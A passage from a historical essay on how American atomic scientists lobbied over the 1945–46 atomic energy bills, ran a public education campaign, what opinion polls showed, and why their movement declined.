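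However, the delay probably had more to do with a lack of information than a lack of courage. People could hardly object to the details of a bill they had not read. Once they had read it, they could criticize it without revealing any secrets. Most of the Met Lab's scientists belonged to an association that was already doing so, so a critic in Chicago did not have to wait for others to speak out. According to TIME, some scientists talked of violating the Army's security regulations to force a showdown. Thresholds would have mattered much more for such a violation, because the government could prosecute one physicist far more easily than several hundred.

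If scientists were mainly taking their opinion of the bill from respected colleagues, as in an information cascade, the telegram should have calmed them, since it carried the endorsement of three of the most respected physicists in the country. It did not calm those at Chicago or Oak Ridge. At Los Alamos, though, many scientists were willing to believe Oppenheimer when he told them that the panel was working to improve the bill and that public opposition from them would be counterproductive. People with access to the same text reacted differently depending partly on whom they trusted, so they were not all responding independently to the bill. Colleagues clearly influenced one another in October, but some of that influence discouraged scientists from speaking out.

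The timing is also consistent with scientists protecting their professional interests. But if they had cared only about their laboratories, they would have had little reason to complain that the bill ignored international control.

### Why the bill failed

May's House Military Affairs Committee reported an amended version of the bill, with additional minority views, in *Atomic energy act of 1945* (1945). The House never passed the bill, although the National WWII Museum writes that it passed easily there. In the Senate, Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, delayed it with a parliamentary maneuver, and by December the opposition there was so strong that the bill did not come up for discussion.

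Vandenberg was interested in atomic energy before the scientists began their protest. According to the Evening Post's *Use of Atomic Energy* (1945), a New Zealand newspaper report from Washington, he had moved by September 7 to create a joint committee of six senators and six representatives to investigate it. Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, had introduced a bill to put atomic energy under federal control and ban private exploitation. Both men therefore had reason to resist a plan that sent the subject to the military affairs committees, whatever the scientists thought of it. The proposal for a joint committee failed, but McMahon persuaded the Senate to create a Special Committee on Atomic Energy and became its chairman. Its eleven members, listed by the American Institute of Physics, included Vandenberg and Johnson, the sponsor of the bill that McMahon wanted to replace.

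Truman began to withdraw his support for the bill in early November. John Snyder, who ran the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, had given him a critique of its limited emphasis on research into peaceful uses, with a recommendation that a new bill draw on scientific expertise. The museum concludes that the scientists' testimony and the public outcry changed Truman's mind, and Snyder's critique does resemble the scientists' arguments.

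But some of Truman's staff may also have had their own reason to dislike the bill before any physicist complained. The museum writes that neither the Bureau of the Budget nor any other agency approved the bill before it went to Congress, although Atomic Archive writes that the affected agencies did approve it.

### The McMahon bill

McMahon's committee opened its hearings on November 27 with scientists as its main witnesses. Condon advised the senators, who spent much of the next month learning basic physics. The scientists' associations were optimistic because they thought a senator who understood the basics of atomic science would be competent to write nuclear policy. Some people in government kept telling the associations that scientists were not competent to discuss policy at all.

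On December 20 McMahon introduced a new bill, S. 1717. Its first version represented the views of the project's scientists, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, and it addressed their objections almost point by point. The commissioners would be full-time civilians responsible to the President. Only the commission could produce fissionable material, the uranium-235 or plutonium needed for a bomb. Others could license the patents on devices and processes, which would keep any one company from monopolizing the field. The commission would report every quarter, and international agreements would override any conflicting provisions of the law.

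The new bill was nearly the opposite of the old one on secrecy. It capped penalties at those of the Espionage Act. Its opening section called for "free dissemination of basic scientific information," as the Y-12 National Security Complex's *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed* quotes it, and for "maximum liberality" with related technical information.

Hearings on the bill began on January 22, 1946. James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, raised the first serious objection. He wanted a formal liaison between the commission and the armed forces. On January 28 the Federation's witness, the biochemist Harrison Davies, replied that the military should have no control over a subject so important to foreign policy. He claimed the support of more than 1,500 Manhattan Project scientists and engineers and thousands of other scientists.

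Truman then sided with the scientists. In a letter to McMahon, which the Truman Library (1946) dates to February 1, he asked for a full-time commission "composed exclusively of civilians," though he would allow former officers to serve. He also wanted controls on information that would not stifle scientific progress, and he quoted the praise of free inquiry from his October message, which had launched the May-Johnson bill. He explained that he had since received more technical information and had considered public opinion as expressed in the hearings. This is the most direct evidence that the scientists influenced him, since they had been the main witnesses. It is not conclusive, because a president who changes his position has a reason to credit new information whether or not it persuaded him.

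Groves thought the bill's security provisions were weak and objected to the small role it left for the military. He also opposed full-time commissioners and civilian custody of the bombs.

### The spy case and the Vandenberg amendment

On February 16, news broke that Canadian authorities had arrested 22 people in Ottawa on charges of passing information to the Soviet Union, some of it about the bomb. Drueding writes that letters to Congress in support of McMahon's bill nearly stopped almost overnight. The spy case was probably not the only reason. Stalin had given an aggressive speech a week earlier, and by early March he was refusing to withdraw his troops from Iran on schedule and Churchill was warning of an "iron curtain" across Europe.

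Groves used the moment to attack the hearings, claiming that Senate disclosures and "loose talk among irresponsible scientists" had leaked more about the bomb in four weeks than had gotten out during the war. He was badly wrong, because Fuchs and Hall had spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos while he was in charge of security, but he did not know about their spying.

The scientists kept lobbying through the spring and summer, so whatever had made them willing to speak in October survived a serious scare. The members of the public who had been writing to Congress were much less committed. Their letters dropped so quickly that the news is a more likely cause than people gradually losing their nerve as others stopped writing.

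On March 12 Vandenberg proposed an amendment to create a military liaison committee. The commission would have to consult the committee on every matter the committee judged relevant to defense, and the committee could review everything before the commission. Officers could not have overruled the civilians, but they could have claimed a say in almost anything. Two days later, reporters asked Truman about the proposal. In the press conference transcript from the Truman Library (1946), he called it a mistake to believe that "only the military can guard the national security" and said that a civilian group should have full responsibility. He then admitted that he had not read the amendment.

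On March 19 Thorfin Hogness, a chemist at the University of Chicago, went to Washington, where he met General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff, who was enthusiastic about limiting the military's power over atomic energy. With Eisenhower's support, Hogness and Vandenberg reworded the amendment. The liaison committee would now deal only with military applications, and the commission would have to keep it "fully informed." McMahon's committee accepted this version on April 2, with McMahon abstaining. The scientists' associations neither formally approved it nor actively opposed it, though some members thought Hogness could have gotten more if he had asked.

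That April the bill's information provisions changed much more. (Drueding attributes these changes to a House committee, but the bill did not reach the House until June, so McMahon's committee must have made them.) The section "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information." The original bill had left atomic information open unless the commission restricted it, but the new version made it secret unless the commission released it. The committee also doubled the penalties for willful disclosure, to $20,000 and ten years in prison. The Federation's leaders decided to ignore their objections and get the bill passed as quickly as they could.

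### The Act of August 1946

The Senate passed the bill by voice vote on June 1, after two hours. The bill met more opposition in the House. May's committee met behind closed doors, and rumors spread that it was adding two military men to the commission. In July, J. Parnell Thomas, a member of the House Un-American Activities Committee, tried to stall the bill by announcing an investigation of subversive activities at Oak Ridge. Other representatives dismissed this as political maneuvering, but opponents continued to accuse the scientists of disloyalty on the House floor. On July 20 the House passed the bill by 265 to 79, with 71 amendments. According to TIME, one of them put a military representative on the commission.

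A conference committee from the two houses then had to agree on a final text, and the associations telegraphed, phoned and visited its members. Vandenberg led the senators in refusing any military member on the commission, and the House gave way. Both houses passed the result on July 26, and Truman signed it on August 1.

| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 |
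|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Part-time, with a full-time administrator and deputy | Full-time civilians | Five full-time civilians |
| Armed forces | Officers could serve as administrators | No formal liaison | A liaison committee for military applications; the President can order the delivery of weapons to the armed forces |
| Information | The commission could make anything secret | Open unless the commission restricts it | Secret unless the commission releases it |
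| Heaviest penalty | $300,000 and thirty years in prison | No more than under the Espionage Act | Death |
| International control | No provision | Agreements override the law | Leaves room for agreements |

The scientists had kept officers off the commission and left the way open for international control, but they had conceded most of what they wanted on secrecy. The clause on free dissemination was gone, the FBI had gained wide powers, and the maximum penalty was heavier than in the bill they had defeated. The museum's conclusion that the restrictions on sharing scientific knowledge were relaxed is hard to reconcile with a law that made atomic information secret by default, and is true at most by comparison with wartime practice. The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) leaned toward defense even in its opening statement of policy, which called the bomb's military significance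 "evident" and the effect of civilian uses impossible to determine.

Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had just come back from lobbying for the Association of Cambridge Scientists, called the Act "terrible but not as bad as it might have been," according to The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*. He thought it gave only the appearance of civilian control and that the military would still have a very strong influence on the commission. Other scientists in the movement were disappointed too, but they considered it a success overall and thanked both McMahon and Vandenberg.

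### How much the scientists caused

The scientists' clearest effect was to delay the May-Johnson bill. May had planned only one day of hearings, for the bill's supporters, and both Drueding and the museum credit the scientists' protests with the second hearing. The delay gave Snyder, McMahon and Vandenberg time to act on objections of their own. Without the scientists, the bill might well have passed the House that October. Their effect on the Senate is harder to judge, because since early September Vandenberg had wanted a joint committee to take up the subject.

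McMahon would probably have offered a rival bill without the scientists, since he had introduced one a month before they started lobbying. But they had considerable influence on the December version. His first proposal, judging by the brief newspaper account of it, was about federal control and private exploitation. The scientists had been complaining about secrecy, part-time commissioners and the neglect of international control, and the December bill addressed all three.

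The following spring is a rough test of how much the scientists could achieve without strong public support. They lobbied for both civilian commissioners and open information, but won only the first. Truman supported them on civilian control, and Vandenberg eventually did too. Truman had also asked for freedom of research in his February letter, but he signed an Act that made atomic information secret by default. This suggests that the scientists succeeded mainly where powerful allies were prepared to insist on the same thing. The comparison is imperfect because the spy case damaged the argument for openness much more than the argument for civilian commissioners.

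The museum quotes a more generous verdict from a 1948 legal article, which says the scientists became "a major political factor in the formulation of atomic energy legislation." The article is very likely Miller's *A Law Is Passed* (1948). Byron Miller was a lawyer whose papers include drafts of the legislation and are connected with Snyder's office, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Byron S. Miller papers*. He was therefore well placed to see what the scientists did, but he was also close to officials who had been on their side.

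The scientists had insisted since the autumn that there was no atomic secret to guard. This was the point on which they were most expert, but they did not persuade the senators. TIME's *All Over Again* reported that after five months of argument, McMahon's committee agreed only that the United States should keep the secret. The senators were still divided over whether civilians or the military should guard it.

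## The public campaign and what opinion polls recorded

The scientists had planned a nationwide educational effort before the May-Johnson bill drew them to Washington, and from November 1945 they pursued it alongside their lobbying. J. H. Rush of the Federation wrote in The Key Reporter that their message rested on two facts: the American monopoly of the bomb would be brief, and no effective military defense was in prospect. The scientists concluded that the only hope for security was world control of atomic energy.

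Rush said the scientists never thought of control of atomic energy as a panacea. They expected any war between great powers to be an atomic war, so they saw war itself as the real problem. But atomic energy seemed the best place to start, because an agreement would remove a serious provocation to attack and the subject was too new for old disputes to have complicated it.

Someone could accept both facts and still reject the conclusion. If other countries would soon have the bomb and nothing could stop it, the United States might prefer to keep the largest stockpile and threaten to retaliate.

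### The *Bulletin* and its clock

The Atomic Scientists of Chicago published the first issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 1945. Its editors were Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck report, and Hyman Goldsmith. Kennette Benedict, a former publisher of the *Bulletin*, says in *Kennette Benedict's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) that Robert Hutchins gave $1,000 of his own money and $9,000 of the university's to pay for his conference on the bomb and the new publication.

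The *Bulletin* started as a mimeographed newsletter. The editors wanted lay readers as well as scientists, and every issue included an editorial promoting the movement's goals. By the end of its first year, it had a circulation of about 16,000, according to Drueding.

In 1947 the editors turned the newsletter into a magazine. Goldsmith asked Martyl Langsdorf, an artist married to one of the atomic scientists, to design the cover, and she agreed to work without pay. She considered the symbol for uranium but drew the last quarter of a clock face, to convey the urgency she had heard in the scientists' discussions. The clock first appeared on the June 1947 cover, with its hands at seven minutes to midnight, a time Langsdorf chose because, as Benedict quotes her, "it just looked good."

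The first setting was therefore not an estimate of the danger. Benedict thinks nobody originally expected the hands to move. After the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, someone at the magazine moved them closer to midnight, but she does not know who.

### *One World or None*

The movement's most ambitious attempt to explain itself was *One World or None*, a collection of essays that McGraw-Hill published on March 18, 1946. Katharine Way of the Met Lab edited it with Dexter Masters of McGraw-Hill, and Bohr, Einstein, Oppenheimer and Wigner contributed. It cost a dollar and sold nearly 100,000 copies.

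Philip Morrison of Los Alamos had seen the ruins of Hiroshima, but he spent most of his chapter on an imaginary attack on New York because he thought Americans would find it easier to picture. Wigner explained chain reactions by comparing them to burning coal. General H. H. Arnold worked out the economics of bombing and concluded that destruction from the air had become far too cheap.

Louis Ridenour supported the claim that there was no defense, arguing that even very expensive missile defenses would not stop every missile and that, with atomic bombs, anything less than complete success would mean unacceptable losses. Edward Condon returned to the earlier warnings about smuggled bombs. He recalled Oppenheimer telling Congress that the instrument for finding one in a closed crate was a screwdriver.

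Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe thought six years was a reasonable guess for how long any industrialized nation, including the Soviet Union, would need to break the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union needed less time than that.

The contributors agreed much less about what to do. Szilard wanted to change the Espionage Act so that scientists could legally report their own country's treaty violations, and he wanted scientists to spend part of every year abroad. The columnist Walter Lippmann wanted international law to hold individuals, rather than whole states, responsible for violations. Einstein called for an organization above nations with its own military force. In the last chapter, the Federation offered no plan and asked readers to stay informed and write to Congress.

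Elmer Davis, who had run the government's wartime information office, reviewed the book in the *Saturday Review of Literature*. He found the scientists convincing in their own field but complained of their "terrifying unawareness of politics." Drueding thinks Davis was denying that scientists had any business discussing politics. But Davis had a point about the book, because the editors placed Irving Langmuir's essay on relations with the Soviet Union before the formal break that separated the facts from the proposed solutions. A reader could easily have assumed that Langmuir's political opinions were as well established as Wigner's physics.

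### Organizations, money and film

The Federation lacked the money and experience for a national campaign. Two weeks after its founding, its members met representatives of sixty national organizations, including religious, farm, labor and civic groups. The representatives responded by forming the National Committee on Atomic Information. Drueding counts only eleven civilian groups as founders, so perhaps most of the sixty joined later. The committee sent speakers and printed material through its member organizations' existing channels.

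The committee's leaflet, *Education for Survival*, turned the scientists' three points into slogans, beginning with "There can be no secret." The leaflet had sold 30,000 copies by June 1946, and the committee's newsletter, *Atomic Information*, had a circulation of 10,000 in April of that year. Some member groups took the work seriously. At a summer conference of young Congregationalists, 300 delegates re-enacted the hearings of McMahon's committee.

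In the spring of 1946 the committee's director, Daniel Melcher, decided that the public would pay for a much larger effort. Harold Oram, a New York fundraiser, estimated that an appeal headed by a prominent scientist could raise $20,000 a month. The two men went to see Einstein in Princeton, and their meeting led to the creation of the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, with Einstein as chairman. Bethe, Condon, Szilard and Urey joined him.

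The Emergency Committee sent its first appeal by telegram in late May. The appeal included Einstein's sentence that the "unleashed power of the atom has changed everything save our modes of thinking," and it raised nearly $100,000. The money went to the National Committee on Atomic Information and the *Bulletin*. None went to the Federation, because funding a group that lobbied would have endangered the Emergency Committee's tax exemption.

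The scientists also hired a publicist, Michael Amrine, and published articles under well-known names in magazines as different as *Life* and *The Rotarian*. The actress Donna Reed wrote to her former high school science teacher, Edward Tompkins, who was at Oak Ridge, and their exchange led to MGM's film *The Beginning or the End*. The Federation advised on the film but did not endorse it, because the studio had invented too much. The scientists had more control over a short animated film, also called *One World or None*, in which rings of crosses spread over a map of Chicago to show the deaths from one bomb. It was available in more than twenty cities.

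### The argument over fear

The campaigners frightened people on purpose. In *Fallout*, the historian Paul Boyer (1998) quotes the office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago telling one of the group's speakers to "scare them a little" and to add some scientific background. Harold Urey opened his January 1946 article in *Collier's* with "I write this to frighten you" and said that he and every scientist he knew were frightened. A Chicago radio station broadcast a program in which troops closed the city after an atomic attack and let nobody return.

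The campaign's theory was that frightened people would demand the abolition of atomic weapons. Several critics doubted this at the time. Bohr wanted the scientists to say more about the chance for cooperation. The preacher Harry Emerson Fosdick said that nobody had ever been frightened into real brotherhood. The writer Lewis Mumford warned in 1946 that people would stop listening: "The louder they shout to us, the more inaudible their voices become." In the summer of 1947 David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, called fear "an unreliable ally," though his job also gave him a reason to prefer cheerful talk about atomic energy.

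Unlike Mumford, Boyer argues that the fear worked but led people to want more bombs. When Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, a few months after the first Soviet test, the public overwhelmingly supported him. Boyer traces the arms race and the anti-Soviet mood of those years partly to the terror the scientists had encouraged. Rabinowitch had come to a similar conclusion in the *Bulletin* in January 1951. He thought the campaign had left Americans "half-educated," because they had learned how terrible the bomb was without learning that negotiation was the best way to escape it.

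In *Nuclear Protest Movements*, Lawrence Wittner gives the movement more credit. He argues that it helped stigmatize the bomb by publicizing the horror of nuclear war, and made it harder for governments to use the bomb again. He also thinks antinuclear protest slowed some countries' weapons programs. Wittner and Boyer could both be right, since a frightened country might build thousands of bombs and still be very reluctant to drop one. But governments also had other reasons for restraint, especially once their enemies could retaliate.

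The scientists could also reply that the danger was real and that they were describing it honestly. This is a good defense of Urey, who believed what he wrote, but a weaker one of some of the magazine articles. In May 1947 a *Reader's Digest* editor asked Oppenheimer to help with a piece on radioactive warfare that would be as sensational as the facts "which are true or which could be true" would allow.

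### Opinion in the autumn of 1945

Gallup carried out the first poll on the bomb from August 10 to 15, 1945, and asked, "Do you approve or disapprove of using the new atomic bomb on Japanese cities?" Eighty-five percent approved, 10% disapproved and 5% had no opinion. In September George Gallup wrote that people saw the bomb as a threat to mankind but mainly thought it had shortened the war and pointed the way to useful atomic energy.

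The site associations stayed publicly quiet until October 3, so polls from August and September show opinion before the scientists' campaign. *The Quarter's Polls* (Jackson, 1946) collects the results that polling organizations released over the next three months. It includes only polls based on a cross-section of a country's whole population. The table gives release dates, so the interviews took place somewhat earlier. The questions are slightly shortened. NORC is the National Opinion Research Center.

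| Question | Pollster and date, 1945 | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| What is the country's most important problem in the next year? | Gallup, October 20 | Jobs 42%, strikes and labor troubles 32%, controlling the atomic bomb 2% |
| Should the UN Security Council control the secret of the bomb, or should the United States keep it? | Gallup, October 27 | Keep it 71%, UN control 17%, no opinion 12% |
| Can the United States keep the secret, or will other nations develop bombs? | Gallup, October 27 | Others will develop them 65%, can keep it 22%, no opinion 13% |
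| For defense, should the country rely more on making better bombs than others, or on a world organization that prevents their use? | NORC, November 24 | World organization 48%, better bombs 43%, undecided 9% |
| Which comes closest to your view of how the United States used the bomb? | *Fortune*, November 30 | Right as it was 53.5%, should have used many more 22.7%, should have tried an unpopulated area first 13.8%, should not have used any 4.5%, don't know 5.5% |
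| How much danger is there of an atomic attack on the United States within 25 years? | NORC, December 8 | Real danger 59%, slight danger 24%, none 10%, undecided 7% |

The public and the project's scientists had very different views on using the bomb. Only about 18% of *Fortune* respondents would have preferred a demonstration first or no use at all, while 83% of voters in the Met Lab's July ballot had chosen some kind of demonstration. The comparison is a little unfair to the public, because the scientists voted during the war and the *Fortune* respondents answered after the bombs had apparently ended it.

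Most people already accepted the scientists' first point, that the monopoly would not last, but still wanted to keep the secret. If Gallup put both questions to the same people, at least 36% must have expected other nations to develop the bomb and also wanted the United States to keep the secret. These views can be consistent. Franck's committee had itself seen value in delaying other countries, and someone might reasonably want to make the Soviet Union do its own work.

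The answers depended heavily on how the questions were worded. Only 17% wanted the United Nations to control the "secret," but 48% would rely on a world organization to prevent any country from using the bomb. Pollsters who asked who should have the secret assumed that one existed, although the scientists had been telling people that there was none to give away.

The National WWII Museum's *Should Atomic Bombs Never Be Used as a Weapon?* (2018) reports that in October 1945 nearly 70% of Americans thought nobody should ever use atomic weapons again, which is harder to reconcile with the other results. People could have approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and still held this view. But the museum does not give the exact question, so the figure is difficult to interpret.

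### The Cornell surveys of 1946

The most detailed study came the following summer. *Public reaction to the atomic bomb and world affairs* (Crutchfield, Campbell and colleagues, 1947) reported on national surveys in June and August 1946, before and after the bomb tests at Bikini. Two foundations funded the study, and Cornell University administered the money. The researchers combined ordinary polling with longer interviews in which people explained their answers.

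Sylvia Eberhart (1947), who worked on the interviews, summarized them in the *Bulletin*'s June 1947 issue, the first with a clock on its cover. Ninety-eight percent of Americans had heard of the bomb, and nearly everyone thought it was enormously destructive. After the Bikini tests, many people were surprised that more ships had not sunk, but they still thought the bomb was unlike any other weapon, and only about 1% said that anyone had exaggerated the danger. These findings are evidence against Drueding's claim that Bikini left a lasting impression that the scientists had exaggerated, because the first bomb sank so few ships.

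But few people were worried. The interviewers asked, "How worried do you think people in this country are about the atomic bomb?" and then, "How about yourself?" Half said they were not worried at all, and only a quarter said they were worried. One in seven of the unworried argued that there was no threat. Most of the others admitted the danger but said they could do nothing about it, were too busy, or left such things to the government. One man said he saw no reason to worry about the bomb because he picked apples for a dollar a bushel and had everything he needed.

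The first half of the question would have been a good test for pluralistic ignorance, since it asked people what they thought others felt, but Eberhart reports only what they said about themselves. Still, an apple picker had little to lose by telling an interviewer that he was worried. The public was probably calm, rather than hiding alarm that people would have voiced once a few others had spoken first.

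The public had accepted the first of the scientists' three points. Only 2% said other countries would never make the bomb, and only 5% expected them to need ten years or "a long time," though at least a quarter would not guess. Fewer people accepted the second point, that there was no defense. About a quarter agreed, while well over a third thought the United States would develop a defense before any other country had the bomb. They reasoned that if American scientists could invent the bomb, they could invent a defense too. Even fairly well-informed people often believed this.

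People overwhelmingly opposed giving the United Nations control of the bomb, but many did not understand the proposal. A third could not say, even in the most general terms, what the United Nations was for. Most of those who did know of it thought the question was about giving the secret of the bomb to foreigners.

Eberhart also found that some people took comfort from the bomb's power. They thought no government would dare to start a war if nobody could escape the bomb and retaliation was certain. They understood how destructive it was but drew a conclusion quite different from the scientists'.

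The scientists' own publications reached few of these people directly. Less than 1% of the public had learned most of what they knew about the bomb from books, and fewer than four in ten listened to radio programs on world affairs. Newspapers and radio reached far more people, so the scientists may have had some influence through reporters, but the surveys cannot separate that influence from the effect of other news.

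### Whether the scientists changed opinion

In *The Politics of Failure*, Graham (1989) compared 35 national surveys from 1945 to 1950 on international control. Most opinions barely changed, and those that did moved toward the positions of opponents of control.

| Subject | Earlier reading | Later reading |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the UN control of the secret | 14% in favor, September 1945 | 17% in favor, October 1945; still a large majority against sharing it in October 1946 |
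| Turning American bombs over to an international organization, or disarming first | 52% against, June 1946 | 68% against, late 1946 |
| Chances of successful negotiations | A third hopeful, early 1947 | Under 15% thought them "good," October 1947 |
| Expecting the Soviet Union to cooperate | High 40s during the later part of the war | Mid-30s to the end of 1946, then low 20s |

Graham also finds that opposition to building more bombs fell from 48% in the autumn of 1945 to about a quarter by November 1946. The first figure appears to be the 48% who chose the world organization in NORC's question, which did not ask whether to stop building bombs, so the real decline may have been smaller. Graham acknowledges that the wording varied and claims to know only the direction of the change. In 1947, a slim majority still supported a halt in production when pollsters tied it to international control.

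Support for holding negotiations was much stronger. It started above 70% and fell moderately, but a majority still wanted talks after most people had stopped expecting them to succeed. People also strongly favored international inspection. The scientists could cite these results as support for their position, though people had agreed only to holding talks and not to giving anything up.

It is difficult to credit the scientists with much of this. Most people already expected other countries to get the bomb in September 1945, when the associations were still keeping quiet. NORC worded the question two ways that month, and only 5% more people agreed when the interviewer mentioned that scientists expected the bomb to spread. So many agreed without hearing this that the figure could not have risen much. Belief in a defense against the bomb would have been a better test of the scientists' influence,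 and most people had not accepted their view on that by the summer of 1946.

The campaign might still have slowed the shift in opinion against control. Nobody can say how opinion would have changed without the campaign, because there was no comparable group of Americans it didn't reach. The most likely reason for the shift is distrust of the Soviet Union, which affected the whole country and which the scientists could do little about.

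The polls also make Boyer's argument look too strong. In September 1945, before the scientists had tried to frighten the public, 73% already wanted the United States to keep the secret to itself. A year later, only a quarter of the public was worried. Support for building bombs grew during 1946, which fits his account but fits distrust of the Soviet Union equally well. If fear was the cause, the most worried people should have been the most in favor of a larger stockpile, and Boyer offers no evidence that they were. Rabinowitch's complaint that the public was half-educated agrees better with what Eberhart heard in her interviews.

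Graham finds that people who followed world affairs closely were more favorable to international control than the general public, but he sees no sign that their views spread to everyone else. The two groups changed their minds at different times and in different directions, which counts against an information cascade running from the experts through educated citizens to the whole country. The campaign may still have influenced Congress. Graham argues that officials usually mistake the opinions of politically active people for those of the public, and active people were the ones the National Committee on Atomic Information could reach through its member organizations. The scientists may therefore have persuaded Congress that the country was alarmed, even if they had not alarmed most of the public.

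## Why the movement lost strength

The movement began to weaken in the second half of 1946, within weeks of its victory on civilian control. By about 1950 little remained except the *Bulletin* and the Federation's small Washington office. The historian Alice Kimball Smith thought that scientists lost hope as United Nations talks stalled, found the postwar world less terrible than they had feared, and went back to their laboratories. Drueding, who draws on later research in FBI files, argues that the hunt for Communists had also made political speech dangerous. The timing of the decline gives some support to both explanations.

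| Period | Talks on international control | Pressure on scientists | The movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to September 1946 | The United States and the Soviet Union present opposing plans | A House committee's report attacks scientists at Oak Ridge | Daniel Melcher loses his job; the Federation falls into debt |
| 1947 | The UN commission keeps talking without Soviet agreement | Truman orders loyalty checks; newspapers attack Edward Condon | An August appeal raises $30,000 in three weeks |
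| Spring 1948 | The commission reports a deadlock | A House subcommittee attacks Condon | The Emergency Committee stops raising money |
| 1949 | The Soviet Union tests a bomb | The Atomic Energy Commission demands loyalty oaths from research fellows | Chapters campaign against the oath and rethink control |
| 1950 to 1952 | Scientists see little point in more talks | Loyalty rules get stricter | The Federation narrowly avoids financial collapse |

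### The failure of international control

In early 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked a board of consultants to work out how international control could function. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the board, and Oppenheimer was its most influential scientist. Their work, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, came out in March.

The board doubted that inspection would be enough. If each country ran its own uranium plants and promised to use them peacefully, inspectors would have to guess at its intentions, and the country could quickly switch to making bombs. The board therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority to run all dangerous work, including uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material. Countries could keep safer work, such as research with radioactive isotopes. Any national plant for separating uranium would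 break the agreement, so inspectors would not have to judge its purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if one country seized those on its soil, the others would be warned and would have plants on their own soil.

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, kept the Authority but added swift penalties for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have to open its mines and factories while America still had bombs. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban the bomb and destroy those that existed, which meant America would have to give up its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.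 Gromyko also insisted on keeping the veto.

In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote meant little without Soviet agreement, and the commission reported a deadlock in May 1948.

Scientists disagreed about what to do next. Some still trusted the United Nations, while others had decided that only a world government would work. Harold Urey began to consider a limited union of countries willing to give up some sovereignty to defend themselves against totalitarianism. Edward Teller, who was outside the movement, wrote that if control was unattainable, scientists had a duty to keep the country prepared for war.

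The scientists did not agree on why the talks had failed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Newsletter* (1948) reports a small survey from December 1947 that listed ten possible reasons for the Soviet refusal. About 75% of respondents thought Soviet leaders' fear of letting inspectors in was a significant reason, but only 20% thought it was the main one. Recent visitors to Russia had told the Federation that party leaders there believed Gromyko had proposed inspection and the Americans had turned it down.

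After the Soviet test, members began to reject parts of the original plan. In the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949), a committee at Brookhaven, a new government laboratory on Long Island, called the argument over the veto irrelevant. It reasoned that the control agency would already have given its warning by the time a country vetoed action against itself in the Security Council. It also thought UN ownership was unnecessary if inspection was good enough. Another chapter declared the all-at-once scheme dead and suggested starting with a pledge not to use the bomb first. The Federation's Council said the deeper problem was that the United States was trying to limit atomic weapons while relying on its lead in them to defend Western Europe.

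### Money and members

The Federation ran into financial trouble before the UN talks faltered. It spent $23,368 in the first eight months of 1946, according to Drueding, and by September it owed $10,000, more than three months' spending at that rate. Last-minute gifts from members saved it. The talks were only three months old at that point, so despair over them is an unlikely cause. The fight over the McMahon bill had been expensive, and once the bill was signed, people had less reason to give.

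The Emergency Committee still had money but could not give it to a group that lobbied. Some of the Federation's leaders wanted to seek tax-exempt status, but the member associations refused, because they would have had to stop lobbying and present both sides in all their educational work. In December 1946 the Federation instead founded a separate body, the Association of Scientists for Atomic Education, with $13,600 from the Emergency Committee.

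Fundraising then went well for a time. A file of Urey's correspondence, which opens with letters from Hanszen and Higinbotham (1947), includes a report that an appeal on August 6, 1947, had brought in about $30,000 in a little over three weeks, with no noticeable drop in daily receipts. Harold Oram, the fundraiser, was considering a target of $25,000 a month. Truman had ordered loyalty checks five months earlier and the UN talks were going badly, but neither had stopped the public from giving. (Donors risked less than scientists did, of course.)

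The Emergency Committee ended its campaign in June 1948. In a memo that May, Oram explained that the committee still had at least 15,000 supporters, but its members no longer agreed on what to tell them. Only eight of its twelve members had signed its latest statement, which called for more education and continued faith in the United Nations. Oram thought the committee had nothing to raise money for without a clear position. The committee stopped for lack of a program while it still had donors, which is the best evidence that the failure of international control damaged the movement. The Association of Scientists for Atomic Education closed when the committee's money ran out, and the National Committee on Atomic Information suffered badly.

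The Federation continued with very little staff or money. In February 1948 its Washington office consisted of an executive secretary and a bookkeeper, with help from a research secretary. The executive secretary asked in the newsletter whether the struggle was worth the effort. For 1952 the executive committee recommended a budget of $6,250, or about $520 a month, less than a fifth of the monthly rate in 1946. The Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1952) describes this as an improvement on the year before, when the organization had faced financial collapse.

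Membership held up better at first and was still nearly 2,500 in 1948. But by 1952, 57% of members belonged to no local chapter, and only 70% to 80% of these unattached members renewed each year. At that rate, their number would halve in two or three years without new recruits. Their isolation may have mattered as much as their number. An unattached member in a university department might not know any other member, whereas a scientist at the Met Lab in 1945 could see that nine in ten colleagues had joined.

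### Surveillance and the dismissal of Melcher

The government was watching the movement by the summer of 1946. In *A State of Rumor*, the historian Jessica Wang (2016) cites a September 1946 memorandum from the FBI's file on the Federation, with a marginal comment by the bureau's director, J. Edgar Hoover. Hoover also passed on to a friend of Truman's an informant's claim that a huge Soviet spy ring in Washington included Acheson and Condon, and that the McMahon committee's work was probably part of the plot.

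According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Early FAS and the FBI*, the FBI investigated the Federation and did not find that Communists dominated it or that its policies were pro-Communist. Some of the wilder suspicions came from officials outside the bureau. The commander of the Office of Naval Research's San Francisco branch sent a Navy scientist, apparently against his will, to join the local chapter and report on it. In the 1950s Willard Libby, a chemist on the Atomic Energy Commission, asked whether the Attorney General had considered putting the Federation on his list of subversive organizations.

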